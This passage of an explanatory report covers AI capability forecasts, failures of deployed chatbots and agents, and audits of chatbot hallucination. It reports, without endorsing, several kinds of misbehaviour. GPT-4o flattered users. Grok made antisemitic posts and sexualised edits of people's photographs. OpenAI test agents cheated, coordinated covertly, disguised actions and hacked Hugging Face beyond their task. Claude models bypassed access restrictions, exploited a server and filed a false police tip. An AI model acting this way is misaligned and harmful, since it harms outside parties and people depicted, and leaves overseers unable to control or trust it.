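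This ability was noticed before release. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, before its launch, and OpenAI gave the model its highest cyber rating, "Critical", at release. In August, OpenAI had said that preliminary tests of the first Astra model could not rule out that level, while it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. OpenAI therefore anticipated the danger, although the speed surprised the people who had built the test.

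### How well can anyone forecast abilities?

Forecasts work best for the quantity that training directly improves, the model's average prediction error. Wei and colleagues note that this error follows a regular curve as computing power grows by a factor of more than 10 million. But they could not use that curve to predict the size at which a model would gain a particular ability.

Forecasters have had more success with trends across many tasks, though these can change quickly. The AI Security Institute tracks the longest cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections again, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past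 earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would grow nearly threefold at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the revised one.

Predictions about particular abilities are even less reliable. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI systems that solved the games might need many more moves than people. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the second harness, used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. This forecast and the institute's both underestimated AI, but two prominent misses do not show that forecasters are always too cautious, because accurate forecasts and disappointing models attract less attention. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

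Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer" to allow for this uncertainty. Developers would switch on protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous, leaving room for improvements after release. The size of the buffer is hard to choose. A buffer that allowed for one doubling in the length of cyber tasks models can complete would have lasted eight months by the institute's November 2025 estimate, but less than five by its estimate three months later.

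## What have released systems done that nobody intended?

A system can also do harm with abilities that its developer intended, such as writing a friendly reply, editing a photograph or filling in a web form. In most of the chatbot cases below, the trouble followed a change to the reward used in training, the standing instructions or the tools. Users of a chatbot mostly share the same version, so such a change can affect all of them within a day or two. In an April 2025 post that the Longterm Wiki has copied, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default could not suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

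### Bing's chatbot in 2023

Chatbots behaved in unintended ways in public long before ChatGPT. In 2016, Microsoft released one named Tay on Twitter. Users provoked it into making racist and antisemitic statements in less than 24 hours, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and Microsoft took it down.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a model from OpenAI. Early users published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that its replies sometimes copied the user's tone. The company also found that some people were using the search tool for entertainment. Ten days after the launch,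 Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The limit made the worst replies much rarer without any change to the model, but it made the product less useful, and Microsoft began to relax it within days.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats Bloomberg's report that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

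The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal for reinforcement learning. The new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

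A made-up example shows how a small increase in the weight given to users' ratings can make a model more flattering. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the training program compares a frank reply with a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Training then makes flattering replies more likely, and the habit can spread to conversations about other subjects, such as medicines or marriage.

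Before the release, OpenAI ran the update through its standard sets of test questions, with generally good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests concentrated on users with bad intentions, although they also covered some sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who got the new version with those of users who had the old one, and the small group seemed to like the update.

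That result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people use the product. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them, so the test shared some of the training's flaw.

The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model and said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

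Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for roughly five days, including its gradual release and withdrawal.

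OpenAI published this account only four days after it began the withdrawal and called its explanation an early assessment. The account reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time to find which mattered most. It is still unusually informative because it shows that the company overruled a warning. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, as possible reasons to stop a release.

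OpenAI also promised to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it publishes safety reports mainly for big new models. Someone who had come to trust ChatGPT's advice in March had no easy way to know that a different version was answering in late April. Some users relied on such advice with much more serious consequences, which a later section covers.

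### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025, it began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" in those replies. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and that its remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission.

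Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the surrounding software accidentally restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Nobody had retrained the model this time. According to Dataconomy, the instructions included directions to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone and context of the post that Grok was answering. Grok was therefore under instructions to answer hateful posts in kind. Microsoft had described a similar tendency in Bing's chatbot, which copied users' tone without being instructed to.

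The update was live for 16 hours. Grok's replies were public, so outrage spread quickly, and xAI paused the replies on the evening of 8 July. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's first statement, which said the company had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it and credited X's users with helping it find problems quickly. The replies resumed on Saturday 12 July, after xAI had removed the old code and apologised. xAI also published Grok's new system prompt.

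The old instructions may not be the whole explanation. On 6 July xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and deleted the line on 8 July. Musk gave another reason on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". These explanations are compatible, since a model that readily follows its users will do more damage if it is also instructed to match their tone. None of them explains where the antisemitic material came from. The model must have learned to write such things in training, and the instructions made it more likely to do so.

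It was also the second such failure in two months. In May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and published the prompt afterwards. Developers can quickly fix a chatbot by editing its system prompt, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but a bad edit can change its public behaviour just as fast.

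### Grok's edited photographs

In late December 2025, X gave users a quick way to edit pictures with Grok, including photographs that other people had posted. Users soon began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis, in transparent clothes or in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly, sometimes directly beneath the woman's own photograph.

Three estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made range from 6,700 to roughly 11,400 an hour. Booth cites the lowest. The *New York Times* later estimated that at least 1.8 million of the over 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women, or about 8,300 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, which gives the highest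 hourly rate, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

The estimates differ partly because their definitions and periods differ. The campaign group included men and children, and it counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. It did not check what the original photographs looked like or whether the people in them had agreed, so its total is not a count of victims. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 sampled images. Even so, all three estimates put the output at thousands of images an hour, far more than people could have produced with ordinary photo-editing software.

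On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image-making on the site to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still abuse the feature, and people could still make images in Grok's separate app. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. In February, Reuters reporters could still get such images from Grok, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

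Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations.

How far xAI intended any of this is debatable. Grok had offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content since the previous summer, so the company had chosen to be more permissive than its competitors. Musk pointed out that Grok made images only when users asked for them, and said that it would refuse illegal requests. He blamed any failure to refuse on hostile prompts and said xAI would fix the problem. The people who made these requests were misusing Grok, but most of them did not need a clever prompt, because X had put the tool beside other people's photographs and Grok accepted plain requests. Software that could undress people in photographs had existed for years, but X made it much easier to use, and both the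 victims and the audience were already on the site.

### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

A fault in an agent can cause harm outside the company even when no customer is involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. The two groups published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

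The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The test's designers had not realised that some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used in the way the task required.

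Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July some found traces of other agents in a shared part of the system, and one set up what METR calls an unsanctioned message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and one was assigning work to hundreds of others.

The agents had worked out the correct answers to their tasks on the first night, but most of their later effort went into making those answers look legitimate. Hundreds of them spent days on this because they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. According to METR, OpenAI had not put that check in place, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

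About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, beginning on 11 July. Their messages and reasoning suggest that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents also acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack wound down. OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

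Earlier reports described the incident differently. On 31 July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), relying on OpenAI's first announcement, described a single agent that broke into outside computers over five days, apparently to find the test's answers. METR's account deserves more weight on the motive and the number of agents, because its investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The five days probably include the preparations as well as the attack.

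METR's investigation also had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on other AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and METR says that any other important removal is noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigation did not cover a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

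OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype, which METR describes as highly persistent. OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype, which is some reassurance to ChatGPT users, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the models in the experiment, and keeping a model unreleased did not protect Hugging Face.

This case partly resembles the chatbot failures, although no update caused the agents' behavior. Copies of the same model tend to respond to the same problem in similar ways, so one badly designed set of tasks led many agents to look for a way to cheat. The message board then spread one agent's ideas, including the mistaken belief about the scoring, to hundreds of others.

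### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic also found problems with its own models that summer. In the most serious incidents, which it reported on 30 July and 9 September, Claude took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. To test whether the model had mistaken a real target for a simulated one, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude acted alone in every incident and made no attempt to hide its actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

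A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases from more ordinary work. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own web access. Some of the cases involved websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool, so it exploited a weakness in the university's server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and took data from a state agency without paying the required fee.

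Anthropic says that most of these cases were forms of "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Persistence also makes agents useful. A customer who asks an agent to book a train wants it to try again when a page fails to load. But a model that has learned to finish its tasks can treat a deliberate restriction as the same kind of obstacle as a failed page.

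The best-known case does not fit that explanation well. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already public, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, one page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact details blank and submitted the form.

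Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model treated a real police form as a practice exercise, and the gap in its instructions allowed it to submit the form.

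The practical damage was small because the police website marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. Anthropic said the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police took the incident more seriously, saying that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families". A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

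Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. Grok's posts had caused an outcry within a day because thousands of people could see them. A form that an agent submits during an automated test may have no human reader, so the developer has to look for the mistake.

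Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. It has also built a tool that blocked every case in the report in testing, though this test was fairly easy because Anthropic already knew what the tool had to catch. The company is changing Claude's training as well, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic acknowledges training alone is not enough, at least in the short term.

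## Why do chatbots state falsehoods, and how often?

Most of the failures in the previous section followed a bad update, a bad instruction or a badly designed test. Chatbots also state falsehoods without any of these. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

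### Predicting plausible text

From millions of similar sentences in its pre-training data, a model can learn that a date is very likely to follow "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". It can learn which date only if the data contain it. Otherwise many dates look about equally plausible, and the model may give a different one each time. It rarely misspells the month, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the data.

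Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem by comparing two tasks, producing statements and sorting them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of plausible errors. A language model assigns every statement a probability, so one can use it to sort the mixture by counting a statement as valid if its probability is above a set threshold. The theorem links the model's mistakes in the two tasks:

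error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *V*/*E* − *δ*

*V*/*E* is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. For birthdays it is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and pre-training tends to keep it small. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will misclassify about half of them, so the theorem implies that nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

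This result holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. Real training data also contain mistakes, which base models copy. Post-training removes some common ones, such as conspiracy theories.

The theorem covers models whose probabilities still match the training data. Post-training can change those probabilities, so the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would want to use it.

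### Facts that the training data barely cover

The theory also predicts which facts a model will get wrong. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. With so many people mentioned only once, the data have probably missed many others. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations so far that occur exactly once. Here, about one in five further birthday statements would be about someone the data had not covered.

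Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), used this estimate to show that a calibrated base model must hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper extended the result to models that receive questions and can decline to answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

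The same reasoning applies to a small town's parking rules or a little-known academic's thesis. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Users are probably also least able to spot mistakes on such subjects.

Chatbots can also make errors when the question contains all the information they need. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Models process text in chunks, in this case "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so they do not directly receive individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

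### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training teaches models, to some extent, to admit when they don't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do not push this further because of how the industry grades models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing would be worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right. If the test instead deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, a guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model scores better by abstaining.

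The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If the examiner wants answers only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and 9 above 90%. Some human exams already deduct points for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. However, o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy, the percentage of all questions answered correctly.

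Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy score would have a reason to leave the check out. The researchers propose adding the penalty for wrong answers to existing tests and stating it in each question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

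The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the theorem. The experiment added a check to finished models, so it could not show whether training under the new scoring would make models hallucinate less. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI when the first version appeared, and an explanation that puts much of the blame on the industry's tests is convenient for the company. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so they can penalise confident errors without waiting for the public tests to change.

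### Poor sources and false premises

Search can introduce errors when it returns old or unreliable pages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, collected many examples for an audit with the BBC. According to its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each told a broadcaster in late May 2025 that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. In another answer, Copilot cited a BBC article from 2006 when it reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

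A chatbot can also misreport a good source. Gemini stated that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs punished the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. In other cases, chatbots combined articles from different stages of a developing story, which may be one reason all four assistants in the audit had difficulty reporting the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake accurately.

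A chatbot that reports its sources accurately can still state falsehoods when most of the pages on a subject are wrong. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Some of these questionable sources are propaganda planted for chatbots to find, which a later section covers.

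A chatbot can also state a falsehood because the user's question assumes one. In ordinary text, an explanation usually follows a "why" question, so a model that continues the pattern will explain an event even if it never happened. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* points out that sycophancy can make this worse, because it makes a model less likely to contradict the user.

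Models differ widely in how often they make up information about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names. The instructions allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species, but the models still gave information about the non-existent microbes in 33.6% of all responses. The best model, OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano, did so for 0.5% of the names, and the worst, a small version of Meta's Llama, did so for 92%. Larger models were not always better, since the full GPT-5 did slightly worse than gpt-5-nano.

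A chatbot can also deny that a real event happened. The Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because of a fault in their spacecraft. Gemini denied this and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

### The EBU and BBC audit

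For the same audit, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared questions in 14 languages. The questions came from the broadcasters' audiences, and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, including some to local questions, but the main figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

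The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of these answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. When minor problems are included, 81% of answers had at least one problem.

An entirely true answer could still count toward the 45% if it had a significant sourcing problem, such as citing no source or linking to a page that did not support it. Gemini had by far the highest overall rate, at 76%, mainly because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers. The journalists also found that 12% of the answers containing quotations had significant errors in those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity supplied two quotations that appear to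 be invented and altered a third.

The rate of significant problems varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing issues, journalists found them in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, and the share with an accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough, with only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. It may understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of some products and the second used free ones.

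Broadcasters have a stake in these results because chatbots compete with them for audiences, and the journalists were judging how assistants had used their own organisations' work. But their examples include many plain errors that anyone can check. The models tested are also out of date. ChatGPT, for example, was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

### NewsGuard's audits

In a narrower test, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, picks ten false claims that are spreading online and checks whether leading chatbots repeat them. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard gives each chatbot three prompts per claim. One is neutral, another assumes that the claim is true, and the third is designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

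In the best-known result, from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them more willing to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that both changes made chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation.

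The headline is misleading because refusals fell. In August 2024 the chatbots answered only 69% of the prompts and repeated falsehoods on 18%, so about 26% of their answers contained falsehoods. That share rose to 35%, an increase of roughly a third.

| Share of prompts | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Chatbot declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
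| Chatbot debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

Even this smaller increase may not mean that chatbots got worse at judging claims. In 2024 they may have refused the hardest prompts. If they had answered those prompts and got 55% of them wrong, their overall rate that year would have been 35%. The share of prompts that led to a correct debunking rose from 51% to 65%, and NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the overall change is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and for someone checking a rumour it is probably much worse.

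The results also change a lot from month to month, because NewsGuard uses new claims each time. In June 2025, NewsGuard counted 94 false answers among 330, or 28%. The rate was 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% in August. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much in two months, so comparing any two months gives only weak evidence of a trend.

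NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly audits of 11 chatbots. The rate was just over 28% in the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), about the same as in June 2025. NewsGuard ran the next audit in May, but the public summary, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no percentage.

Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable, since each is based on only 30 answers. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude had the lowest rate of false answers, at 10% (three answers), followed by Gemini at 16.67% (five answers). That difference could easily be due to chance.

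Failure rates also vary with the language of the question. In a NewsGuard audit in seven languages, they were above 50% in Russian and Chinese, though these rates include refusals (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*).

### NPR and Full Fact

In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, tested chatbots and search engines on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six chatbots most used in the United States, and NPR collected results from four search engines.

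The chatbots debunked the stories roughly three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

NPR then compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, counting only complete failures to challenge a false story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though the standard for search was lenient. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, but a user might easily click on one bad link among several good ones.

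The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Overall, they still debunked the stories more than half the time. Google's summaries were right most of the time, Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google's users cannot turn the summaries off.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on a wider range of subjects for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Its staff asked several leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

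Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave old rules or figures as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland could therefore go wrong by following an answer that is correct for England. When the questions were repeated, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, which a single test would have missed.

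Full Fact's results were worse when it chose falsehoods that were already circulating. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had given misinformation about fake images and false claims online, both before and after the charity published its own fact checks.

### Why the figures differ

The audits differ in what they asked and in what they counted as a failure, so their percentages do not measure the same thing.

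| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, May–June 2025 | 30 news questions from audiences | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% (20% for accuracy) |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false claims, each put in three ways | Repeating the false claim | 35% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories, each put in two ways | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
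| Full Fact, 2026 | 22 factual and civic questions | Faults under five criteria | Mixed results |

The fall from NewsGuard's 35% to NPR's 25% a year later may reflect differences between the tests rather than progress. NPR left out the prompts designed to defeat safeguards and tested six popular chatbots, while NewsGuard's longer list included less common ones such as Inflection's Pi. Both differences probably made NPR's test easier, but its stricter definition of success made it harder. Nobody has separated these effects from any real improvement.

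The measured rate of false answers depends partly on how auditors score answers that repeat a false claim but add a warning. Meta AI told NPR's testers that a French magazine had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. The magazine had published no such story; the claim came from a fake video. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count the answer as a debunking, but an auditor who gave credit for any warning might have.

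Google and DuckDuckGo made a similar point about NPR's test. Google said that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that questions like these are rare. Microsoft replied that its answers were based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources.

Google is right that the test cannot measure how often its users receive false answers. People seldom ask about Russian propaganda, and an audit made up entirely of questions designed to elicit false answers will produce a higher rate of them than ordinary use. Google's point about useful context is less convincing for the AI summaries, because NPR found that, unlike Meta AI, they tended not to give mixed answers. Microsoft's reply doesn't help a user when the search results are wrong.

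After NPR shared its findings, Bing no longer produced summaries for the questions it had gotten wrong, and Google said that some of its answers had changed. These fixes help anyone who asks the same questions, but a new test would need different questions to show how the products handle unfamiliar falsehoods.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers define hallucination rates in even more ways than the auditors do. According to AIgazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on prompts resembling real conversations and found that 0.8% of its claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. These figures are compatible because an answer contains many claims. If an answer makes seven claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, it has about a 5.5% chance of containing an error.

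A third figure for the same model is nearly twice as high. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites Mashable's report on OpenAI's documentation, gives a rate of 10.9%, down from 16.8% for GPT-5, and notes that the rate is lower with web browsing. The 5.8% may therefore come from tests with browsing.

Refusals affect these figures as much as they affect NewsGuard's. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, covers a test of factual questions in several languages. Mythos answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and said it was unsure about 55.2%. It attempted only about 45% of the questions and got about 27% of those wrong. The 12.1% error rate was the lowest among the models Anthropic compared, but a user who wants an answer might care more about the 27%. In a separate test, Mythos rejected false premises 80% of the time,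 compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 by correctly answering 57% of the questions on a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Yet it had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of those instead of abstaining, so it was wrong on about 37% of all the questions and declined about 6%. Kalai and colleagues would expect this behaviour from a model that does well on accuracy.

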